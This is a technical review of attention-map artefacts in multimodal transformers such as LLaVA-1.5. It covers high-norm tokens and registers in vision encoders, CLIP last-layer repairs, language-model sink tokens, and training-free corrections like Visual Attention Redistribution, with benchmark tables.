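# Attention artefacts in the late layers of multimodal transformers, and training-free ways to correct them

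## How an attention map is read from a multimodal model

An attention map is a heat map laid over an image. It shows how much weight a multimodal model (here, a model that takes in images and text and writes text) gave to each part of the image while it processed a particular word. People use these maps to check where an answer came from, but the maps often look odd. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew maps for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and found that when it processed the word "banana", it gave high weights to parts of the image unrelated to the banana. In their examples, the same spots stayed bright whichever word they picked.

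An attention artefact is a region that is bright in the map even though the answer does not depend on what the image shows there. *Where Does Vision Meet Language?* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the map from a model's last layer often has such regions regardless of the question. Several research groups have proposed training-free corrections, which leave the model's weights unchanged and alter either the computation while the model runs or the map afterwards. What such a correction can repair depends on how the map was produced.

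### From image to visual tokens

Many of the measurements in this field come from LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). The model consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. It is old but convenient, because each image patch keeps its own place through all three.

The encoder is ViT-L/14@336px (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), a version of CLIP, a vision network that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. It divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into square patches 14 pixels wide, which makes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. For each patch, it outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers.

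The projector converts these vectors to the length the language model expects. In the original LLaVA, it was a single matrix multiplication, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer neural network instead. In the 13-billion-parameter version, this network converts each of the 576 vectors from 1,024 numbers to 5,120, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). The resulting vectors are called visual tokens. Each one represents one patch of the image inside the language model and has the same form as the vector for a word or a piece of a word.

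The language model is Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA 2. The 7B version has 32 layers, while the image encoder has 24 (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). The model receives the system prompt, the visual tokens and the question, in that order, as one sequence. It then generates the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before producing the next.

BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and the first Qwen-VL compress the image further, with a connector that turns the patches into a fixed number of tokens, so a token no longer corresponds to one patch. To draw a map for these models, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the attention weights from the answer to the tokens by those from the tokens to the patches. LLaVA-1.5 does not need the second set of weights.

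### The attention formula

Each layer of the language model updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector by itself. The formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

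Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the token is to be matched with, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content that gets passed on. The matrices Q, K and V simply stack these vectors for all tokens. For a single pair, a token *i* that receives information and a token *j* that supplies it, the attention weight is

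$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The dot product of query and key is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dot products also tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, *d<sub>k</sub>*, and dividing by its square root keeps them in a range where the model can still learn. The softmax turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. Token *i* then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

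The sum runs only over *m* ≤ *i* because this kind of language model cannot use later tokens. In LLaVA-1.5 the image comes before the question, so no information from the question can reach the visual tokens. With the same system prompt, the keys and values of the 576 visual tokens are therefore identical for every question about an image, and any difference between two maps of that image must come from the text side.

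Each layer runs this computation several times in parallel, with separate learned matrices. Each parallel copy is a head. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe heads as independent of one another: every head moves some information from one token to another and adds its output to a running total. That total is the residual stream. Every token has one, which begins as the token's input vector and collects whatever the layers add to it. In the notation of Kang and colleagues, the attention step of layer ℓ is

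$$\hat{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

where *h* runs over the heads and *W<sub>OV</sub>* is the matrix that turns token *j*'s vector into what the head writes.

An attention map is one slice of the α in this equation. To make one, we choose a text token as *i*, a layer and a head, and take the weights for the 576 visual tokens. We then arrange these weights in a 24 by 24 grid, colour each cell by its weight and stretch the grid over the picture.

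### The choices behind a published map

Each answer yields an attention map for every combination of text token, layer and head. Every published figure is made by selecting or merging these maps, and the method varies between papers.

Reading an attention map starts with choosing a text token. Kang and colleagues use individual words, such as "knife" or "cup", to see where each word's attention weight falls. Zhang and colleagues use the token that opens the answer, so their map relates to an answer the model has not yet written. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) use the last token of the answer, which they say summarises what came before. In a long answer, however, the last token may be about something else altogether.

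The choice of layer can change what an attention map appears to show. Song and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 "What type of plane is this?" about an aircraft with the logo "LAPE" on it. In the first layer the weights were almost uniform, so a reader who saw only that layer would conclude that the model had no focus. The logo grew brighter with depth and peaked near layer 20, while an irrelevant area around the tail stayed bright throughout. Some researchers search for a good layer. *AnswerMap* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-VL-4B and three others, and picked the best layer for each from a sweep over 200 examples. It also drew maps from the last layer and with attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one map.

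Most methods average attention across heads, which hides any differences between them. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) averages the heads in each layer and then zeroes the attention to the beginning-of-sequence token. Zeroing it doesn't affect the pattern over the image, but it changes the attention totals.

The map also depends on whether each head is rescaled before averaging. A head's weights sum to one over the whole sequence, including the text, so the image receives only part of the total. If head A gives 40 per cent of its weight to the image and head B gives 1 per cent, a plain average mostly reflects head A. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki first rescale each head's weights to sum to one over the image, and only then average. A and B then count equally, so half of the map comes from a head that puts almost no weight on the image. The rescaled map also doesn't show how much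 attention the image received in total, a share that shrinks with depth. In an analysis that includes LLaVA-1.6-7B, *Look on Demand* (2026) found that visual tokens receive most of the attention only in the early layers.

None of these choices is wrong, but maps made with different choices are not comparable, and a correction that works on one kind of map may do little for another.

### Why a weight is not yet a contribution

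A bright cell in an attention map does not necessarily mean a large influence, because the attention weight is only one factor in a product. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) writes the output of a head as a sum of terms α*f*(*x*), where α is the attention weight and *f*(*x*) is the value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. It proposes measuring the length of the whole term, ‖α*f*(*x*)‖. For example, a token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a term of length 0.05. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 4 contributes a term of length 0.2, which is four times as long, even though the map shows that token ten times dimmer.

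They tested this on BERT, a text-only model with 12 layers, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The marker that separates two passages receives very large weights in BERT, yet its terms were small. For this marker, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so higher weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths also matched source and target words more accurately than the weights alone.

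Kang and colleagues applied the measure used on BERT to LLaVA-1.5-7B. The visual tokens that stayed bright for every word contributed much less to the text tokens' residual streams than other visual tokens did. Blocking the text tokens from attending to them barely changed performance, while blocking attention to the same number of random visual tokens reduced it sharply. The length of a term is still an imperfect measure because it ignores direction. Two long terms can cancel each other, and a long term may have no effect on the next word the model writes.

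A map can also mislead when the contribution is large, because a visual token may hold more than what its own patch shows. In the image encoder, every patch can attend to every other patch, and in the language model, a visual token can still collect information from the tokens before it. Partly for this reason, Elhage and colleagues avoid calling a token's vector an "embedding". They believe that part of the residual stream is often reserved for information about other tokens, though their own experiments were on very small text models. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) compared maps from layers 2, 8, 16 and 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. It found that a few visual tokens kept receiving attention from the rest of the image, and that the patterns grew more entangled with depth. The paper takes this as a sign that visual information gathers in a few tokens,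 but maps alone cannot prove that, given what Kobayashi and colleagues showed about attention weights.

A bright token over a patch of sky looks the same on the heat map whether it has a tiny value vector or has gathered information about the whole scene. Removing the token loses nothing in the first case but may ruin the answer in the second, even though painting over the sky in the photograph would change little.

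### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. A plausible attention map highlights the parts of the image a person would expect, whether or not the model used them, while a faithful map shows the parts the answer depended on.

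Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a banana and asks what colour the fruit is. The model answers "yellow" and the attention map highlights the banana, so the map looks plausible. *AnswerMap* points out that models can answer questions about images from their knowledge of language alone. Bananas in text are mostly yellow, so the model could have answered without using the image. If it still answers "yellow" after someone paints the banana blue in the photograph, the answer did not depend on that part of the image, and the map was unfaithful.

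Much of the evidence for attention maps concerns plausibility. For questions about text in photographs, Zhang and colleagues compared the attention inside the box containing the answer with the average over boxes of the same size. They first corrected each map by dividing it by the map for a generic instruction. In most layers of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5, the correct box received more attention than average, and this held about equally for right and wrong answers. They conclude that the models can locate the relevant region but fail to make out small details. That may well be so, and a well-placed map can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, because the model may have used the right region and misread it. But the boxes come from human annotators, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using such labels to test faithfulness because they bring in people's ideas of what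 the model ought to do.

They also treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested by erasing those parts and checking whether the decision changes. They expect every method to fail sometimes, and would rather ask how faithful a map is for a particular model and particular inputs.

Any such test needs an attention map, and reading one requires access to the model's weights and internal computations. The companies behind closed models give outsiders only the text and sometimes the probabilities of the output tokens, but these can be used to make other kinds of heat map. *AnswerMap* cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model each band alone and asks whether it contains what is being looked for. Multiplying each row's "yes" probability by each column's gives a grid, so an 8 by 8 grid takes 16 queries. The paper shows maps made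 this way from the closed model GPT-6-sol. These maps record how the model responds to strips of an image and contain no attention weights. Only the developer of GPT-6-sol can check whether its late layers have the same artefacts as those of LLaVA-1.5.

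## High-norm tokens from the image encoder

Some bright spots in a multimodal model's attention map originate in the image encoder, which runs before the language model. These encoders are vision transformers, which use the same kind of attention as language models to update a vector for each image patch, layer by layer. Many also have a class token, an extra vector that corresponds to no patch and whose final state summarizes the whole image. A vision transformer's attention map usually shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch.

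### How the outliers came to light

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) begins by comparing two encoders, DINO and DINOv2, that learned from images without labels. DINO's attention maps followed the outlines of objects so well that a program called LOST could use its features to find objects unaided. LOST did poorly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 was a strong encoder. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, often on plain background. The same spots appeared in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, an encoder trained on labelled images, so DINO was the only one of the four without them.

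The bright patches had unusually long output vectors. In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, most patch vectors had a norm (length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37 per cent exceeded 150, a cutoff the researchers chose by hand. The norms of these tokens separated from the rest around layer 15. High-norm tokens appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They usually occurred at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, so the model could discard what those patches showed and lose little information about the image.

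Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contained with linear probes, simple models that predict one kind of information from a vector. One probe correctly predicted a token's exact position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8 per cent for high-norm ones. A second probe, which reconstructed the patch's pixels, had an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

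The result reversed when a classifier had to identify an image's class from a single token picked at random. On a collection of aircraft photographs, it was right in 17.1 per cent of cases with an ordinary token and 79.1 per cent with a high-norm token, compared with 87.3 per cent with the class token. The gap between ordinary and high-norm tokens was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where they scored 65.8 and 69.0 per cent respectively.

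Darcet and colleagues infer that large, well-trained models detect redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. The probes support the claim that these tokens hold such information, but they can't show why training produces this behaviour. The researchers say they could not fully determine its cause.

On a heat map, a bright patch of sky may therefore stand for information about the whole scene.

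### Trained registers

If a model uses background patches to store information, it may stop when given somewhere else to store it. Darcet and colleagues added registers, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, and trained the encoders with them from the start. The registers take part in attention in every layer, and the model discards them at the end.

Adding registers removed the high norms from the patches in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's maps, though the researchers used four. With registers in DINOv2, LOST located an object correctly in 55.4 per cent of the images in one test set, up from 35.3 per cent without them. For OpenCLIP, the figure fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent, even though the high norms had gone from its patches.

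*DINOv3* (2025) reports that the problem returned in a larger model with seven billion parameters, where high-norm patches appeared in the sky and other empty areas of images. Adding four registers removed them, but changing the attention mechanism left some in place.

### Registers without retraining

Retraining an encoder from scratch takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found a way to add a register to an already trained model. They first looked for the step that creates the outliers. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the largest patch norm jumped after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token's attention to the outlier patches rose immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons (entries in that network's hidden layer) were consistently very active at these patches.

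The correction first identifies such neurons automatically. It runs *M* images through the encoder and records the set *O<sub>i</sub>* of positions in image *I<sub>i</sub>* where the norm exceeds a threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP. It then computes the average activation *a* of every neuron *n* in every layer ℓ up to the point where the outliers form:

$$\bar{a}_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$$

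The neurons with the highest averages are the "register neurons". Jiang and colleagues kept ten for OpenCLIP and 45 for DINOv2-L.

The method then moves the register neurons' activity to an extra token, initially filled with zeros, that it adds to the encoder's input. For each register neuron, it copies the highest activation across all tokens to the added token and sets the neuron's activation to zero on every other token. The large norm then develops on the added token, and later layers attend to it there. The attention map covers only the real patches, so the artefact no longer appears there.

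Applying the same edit to random neurons did not move the outliers. Setting the register neurons to zero without copying their activity anywhere reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20 per cent, so the encoder needs the outliers somewhere.

Another experiment tested whether a patch loses its content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP often misclassifies an object with the name of a different object written on it, and did so in 50.5 per cent of cases in this test. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5 per cent, about the same as when they blanked out the writing in the image. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the intervention changed CLIP's classifications.

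The effect on the maps depended on the encoder. Jiang and colleagues turned last-layer attention maps into outlines of the main object and compared them with human annotations. The overlap for OpenCLIP rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent, although the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 per cent. The overlap for DINOv2 rose only from 38.3 to 38.9 per cent. LOST instead improved with DINOv2, where its success rate rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, but stayed at about 31 per cent with OpenCLIP.

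The method was also tested on LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a multimodal model with a CLIP encoder. Editing 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons and withholding the register from the language model left the average score on eight benchmarks at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. The language model therefore performed about as well without whatever the register had taken over from the outlier patches.

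In the paper's examples, the language model's attention maps also lost their bright spots. One cleaned map showed that the model's attention was in the wrong place for "the man closest to us". Such clues are useful, but the evidence for better maps in this model consists of selected images. The edit also changes the visual tokens, and individual answers can change even when the average score does not, so the cleaned map explains only the edited model's answer.

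### Which findings held up on other encoders

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments of Darcet and colleagues and extended them to more encoders. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model. It also found high-norm tokens mainly on redundant patches in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M.

The link between bright spots and high norms was less general. In DINOv2-L, some patches were very bright in the attention map although their output norms were not unusual, so a search for high-norm tokens would miss them. The choice of layer may explain part of this. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured norms at the final layer, but Jiang and colleagues had found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop there, so they looked for outliers one layer earlier.

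Model size was also a poor predictor of high norms. OpenCLIP-B had higher norms than the much larger OpenCLIP-H, and DeiT3-S had outliers too, while DINOv2-B did not. These results correct a general rule about large models more than they contradict the original data, since Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in the B-size versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III.

Baxevanakis and colleagues then repeated the probes on six encoders. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from ordinary tokens and from the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms.

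| Encoder | Position, ordinary | Position, high-norm | Image class, ordinary | Image class, high-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.48 | 7.60 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.76 | 8.19 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.53 | 7.05 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.05 | 19.18 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| Swin-S | 19.44 | 13.38 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

The finding about global information holds clearly for DINOv2-G, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M. DINOv2-S has no real outliers, so its row only compares ordinary tokens with tokens that have slightly higher norms. The loss of position is harder to establish for OpenCLIP-B. Its high-norm tokens gave slightly better accuracy on exact position than ordinary tokens, but the wrong predictions were further off on average. They were clearly worse for reconstructing pixels, which supports a loss of local detail.

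Swin and PVT are hierarchical encoders, which process an image at several resolutions. PVT-b2 showed the reverse of the original pattern. The position of its high-norm tokens could always be predicted from their vectors, and these tokens were worse for classification. A correction that assumes every high-norm token summarises the image would be wrong for this encoder.

Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on DINOv2, the only model family in their study that had released versions with registers. Registers cleaned the attention maps of DINOv2-G and raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points across four model sizes.

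Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, doubt that high norms are the underlying problem. They measured how similar each patch vector was to the class token and checked whether the most similar patch lay on the main object. For OpenCLIP, it did in 39.8 per cent of images when the model had no registers and 37.6 per cent when it had them. For a standard vision transformer, the figures were 42.7 and 41.5 per cent. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, reached only 45.3 per cent.

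They attribute this to "lazy aggregation". Training rewards a correct description of the whole image but doesn't guide individual patches, so information about the object can spread into the many background patches. In their experiments the bias was present from the start of training, well before the stage at which Darcet and colleagues saw high norms. Restricting attention to small windows in a small model raised the share of top patches on the object from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent.

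Similarity to the class token is not the same as attention, so these results are compatible with cleaner attention maps. But they suggest that background patches can still carry information about the object after registers have removed the high norms. A language model that receives those patches could then use information about the object while its attention map highlights the background.

### CLIP and SigLIP in multimodal models

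Most of these experiments used encoders on their own. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined multimodal models built on CLIP and on SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and text. Of the 576 patch vectors that the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B produces for each image, most had a norm below 60, but three to five exceeded 100.

Probes gave similar results for both encoders. Probes on high-norm tokens from CLIP identified the object's class in 86.5 per cent of test images, against 51.2 per cent for other tokens. For SigLIP the figures were 85.0 and 64.7 per cent. Probes also predicted scene brightness much better from high-norm tokens than from other tokens. Probes on high-norm tokens identified which quarter of the image contained the object only slightly more often than guessing, with 31.0 per cent accuracy for CLIP and 34.5 per cent for SigLIP, against 25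 per cent by chance.

In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found severe outliers in the newer SigLIP 2 as well. In the base model, they appeared in the last few layers and were strongest in the second-to-last. In the larger So400 version, they formed two separate groups. Jiang and colleagues' method removed only one group, so Wu and colleagues had to search for register neurons a second time to suppress both. Image generators trained on the repaired encoder's features produced better images, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether the repair improves a multimodal model's attention maps.

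The second-to-last layer matters because LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual tokens from it. Luo and colleagues found weaker outlier signals in InternVL-2.5-4B, which uses the final layer of its encoder. They also found that high-norm tokens attract extra attention inside the language model, but *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model largely ignores them.

### Repairs to CLIP's last layer

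Another group of training-free corrections addresses a related weakness in CLIP. *ITACLIP* (2024) points out that CLIP's patch tokens never interacted directly with the text during training. This becomes a problem in segmentation, where each patch receives the label whose text vector is most similar to its own, and the resulting maps are noisy. These maps show similarity between vectors rather than attention, but most of the corrections work by changing attention.

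*ClearCLIP* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares several training-free corrections on COCO-Stuff, a set of labelled photographs. Unmodified CLIP-B/16 scored only 4.4 per cent for average overlap with the correct regions. MaskCLIP made each patch in the last layer attend only to itself, which raised the score to 16.4 per cent. CLIP Surgery let patches attend to others with similar value vectors and reached 21.9 per cent. SCLIP scored higher still by combining attention between similar queries with attention between similar keys.

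Lan and colleagues traced much of the remaining noise to the residual connection, which adds each patch's vector from before the attention step (the residual vector) to the attention output. When they tested the two separately, the attention output scored 11.6, more than twice the score of the sum, and the residual vectors scored 0.01. In CLIP, the same few entries of the residual vectors grow extremely large with depth for most patches. The vectors therefore point in nearly the same direction, which makes a patch of dog hard to distinguish from a patch of grass.

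ClearCLIP removes the residual connection from the last layer, along with the feed-forward network that follows attention. It also replaces the usual match between queries and keys with "self-self" attention. In the version that matches queries with queries, the output becomes

$$X = \mathrm{Proj}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QQ^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\right)$$

where Proj is the layer's existing output matrix. Each patch now collects content mainly from patches with similar queries, and the large shared entries no longer swamp the result. Removing the residual part matters most in bigger encoders. In CLIP-L/14 it is much larger than in CLIP-B/16, and there some of the earlier changes to attention made the maps worse.

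*Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that these repairs don't correct errors in the middle layers. *Plug-in Feedback Self-adaptive Attention in CLIP for Training-free Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2025) argues that better attention inside the encoder may not improve segmentation, which depends on the final predictions. Its method feeds the output back to adjust the attention.

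LLaVA-1.5 takes its visual tokens from a layer before CLIP's last, so none of these last-layer repairs would change what the language model receives. Test-time registers can change this input, because they act in the earlier layers where the outliers form.

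## Sink tokens in the language model

The language model also produces bright spots in attention maps, so repairing the image encoder does not remove them all. These spots occur at sink tokens, which receive a large share of attention regardless of the text. Text-only models have sinks too, usually the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that opens every input and has no content.

### Why attention settles on tokens with little content

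An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head has no direct way to add nothing to the residual stream. Suppose a head links pronouns to names, and the current word is not a pronoun. If its weights spread evenly over 600 tokens, the head adds the average of 600 unrelated value vectors.

A sink solves this problem if its key matches almost every query and its value is close to zero. Suppose its match with the query (the number that goes into the softmax) is higher by 10 than that of each of the 599 other tokens. Its weight is then

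$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+599} \approx 0.97$$

The other tokens share the remaining 3 per cent of the attention weight, and the head adds very little. A token that matches the query better than the sink can still take most of the weight, so the head can still pass on that token's information.

Text models have sinks of this kind. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* that earlier studies found that a sink's key acts as a constant bias and that its value is near zero. Kang and colleagues trace the concept to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) and name full stops and line breaks as further examples.

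If heads rely on sinks because they have no other way to suppress their output, giving them one should reduce their need for sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes modified forms of attention that reduce the concentration of attention on sinks or let heads suppress their output directly, which fits this explanation. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) claims to prove that sinks are necessary for tasks in which a model must respond only to a trigger.

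### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) linked sinks to extreme values in a few dimensions of the hidden state, a token's vector at a given layer. These dimensions depend on the model but are the same for every input. In LLaMA-2-7B, they are 1415 and 2533.

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B is derived from LLaMA-2-7B. Kang and colleagues found that it still had massive activations in the same two dimensions after two rounds of further training. These activations occurred in the BOS token and in the visual tokens that received high attention for every word. They first appeared in layer 2 of 32, and the residual stream can carry them forward from there. The sinks persisted until the last layer.

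*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* traces this change in LLaVA-1.5-7B mainly to the feed-forward network of layer 2. After that step, the hidden states of the visual sinks point in almost the same direction as that of the BOS token. The tokens that will become sinks are already similar when they enter the language model, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 across different images. Because the image comes before the question, the bright spots stay in the same places whatever word someone asks about.

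Massive activations also help explain the attention sink tokens receive. Each layer rescales the hidden state before computing the key. If two entries dominate the hidden state, the key depends mostly on them and hardly at all on what the patch shows.

### A score for finding visual sinks

To identify sinks, Kang and colleagues compare the largest value in the sink dimensions with the typical size of all entries:

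$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x[d]|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x[k]^2}}$$

Here *x* is the hidden state, *D* is its number of entries and 𝒟<sub>sink</sub> is the set of sink dimensions. The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, so an average entry scores about 1. A token counts as a sink in a layer if its score there is at least 20. In LLaMA-2-7B, where *D* is 4,096, a score of 20 means that a single entry accounts for about 10 per cent of the vector's squared length.

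The threshold came from a plot of scores against attention weights for 100 questions. Visual tokens with large weights fell into two groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. A few tokens with high scores received little attention, so they do not appear as bright spots on the attention map. The dimensions also change with the language model. They are 2100 and 4743 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 458 and 2570 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

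Most visual sinks lay in the background, but so did most visual tokens overall, so location alone is a poor way to recognise a sink. In one set of photographs with outlined objects, the background held 90.5 per cent of the sinks and 82.9 per cent of all visual tokens. In a second set, the figures were 93.7 and 90.5 per cent.

### How little the sinks contribute

In Kang and colleagues' masking experiment, LLaVA-1.5-7B did almost as well without its visual sinks but much worse without random visual tokens. They tested the model on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a named object is in the image. They masked the sinks by setting their attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so the sinks' weights became zero and the other weights summed to one.

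The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in this experiment. The model was not trained with connections blocked in this way, and the random tokens changed from layer to layer whereas the sinks mostly stayed the same. The second weakness makes the comparison between sinks and random tokens less reliable, but it doesn't affect the finding that blocking the sinks had little effect.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* supports the result with a different method. It removed the sink tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input, and the average score across several kinds of benchmark stayed at 52.7. The attention they had received moved to sinks in the system prompt.

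Kang and colleagues also found that visual sinks added shorter vectors to the residual stream than other visual tokens did. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured the sinks' contribution in newer models, at the layer where the sinks were strongest. They compared the sinks' share of the attention within the image with the length of the sinks' combined contribution, as a percentage of the length of the whole attention output.

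| Model | Share of attention within the image | Contribution relative to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 29% | 3% |
| Pixtral-12B | 77% | 16% |

The two columns have different denominators because the output also includes contributions from the text tokens. Still, removing the sinks hardly changed the direction of the output. The sinks receive high attention because of their keys, but they contribute little because their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for the image tokens.

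### Visual Attention Redistribution

If the attention on sink tokens is unused, moving it to the rest of the image might improve the model's performance. Kang and colleagues propose a training-free correction based on this idea, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), which changes the attention weights while the model runs.

VAR first selects "image-centric" heads. It discards every head that gives less than 20 per cent of its attention to the visual tokens. For each remaining head, it computes the share of this visual attention that goes to tokens other than sinks:

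$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{visual non-sinks}} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{visual tokens}} \alpha_j}$$

A head qualifies if *r* reaches a threshold, which Kang and colleagues set to 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for tests of hallucination and 0.9 for tests of visual detail. VAR repeats the selection for every text token, so different heads can qualify at different tokens. It leaves the last layer unchanged.

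In the selected heads, VAR takes 60 per cent of the weight from every sink and divides it among the other visual tokens in proportion to the weights they already have:

$$\alpha'_j = \alpha_j + \Omega\,\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{m \in \text{visual non-sinks}} \alpha_m}, \qquad \Omega = 0.6\sum_{s \in \text{sinks}} \alpha_s$$

Suppose a head gives 50 per cent of its attention to the BOS token, 10 per cent to visual sinks, 30 per cent to other visual tokens and 10 per cent to the question. Then *r* is 0.75, which meets the threshold for the hallucination setting. VAR moves 36 percentage points from the sinks to the other visual tokens, raising their share from 30 to 66 per cent. Each of these tokens gets 2.2 times its old weight, so their ranking by weight within this head stays the same.

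The example also shows that text sinks can supply most of the redistributed attention. A gain from VAR therefore doesn't prove that visual sinks were harming the model, since the benefit may come from moving attention from the text to the image.

The gains were consistent but mostly small. The table gives scores on four benchmarks before and after applying VAR. GQA and VizWiz contain questions about photographs, and MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP confuses. The POPE scores are accuracies.

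| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 63.3 → 64.9 | 53.6 → 57.2 | 85.5 → 86.6 | 24.7 → 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

There are reasons to be cautious about some of these numbers. MMVP has only 300 images, and Kang and colleagues chose VAR's settings using a random tenth of the questions from benchmarks they also used for evaluation. Two results on another test, MMHal-Bench, are hard to reconcile, because GPT-4's average rating of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers rose from 2.41 to 4.09 while the share of hallucinated answers fell only from 44.1 to 43.5 per cent.

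VAR must select which heads to change. When it changed every head in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. This suggests that the model needs at least some of its attention on sinks. Many heads may keep their output small by attending to the BOS token, so moving that attention to the image would make them add content where they normally add almost none.

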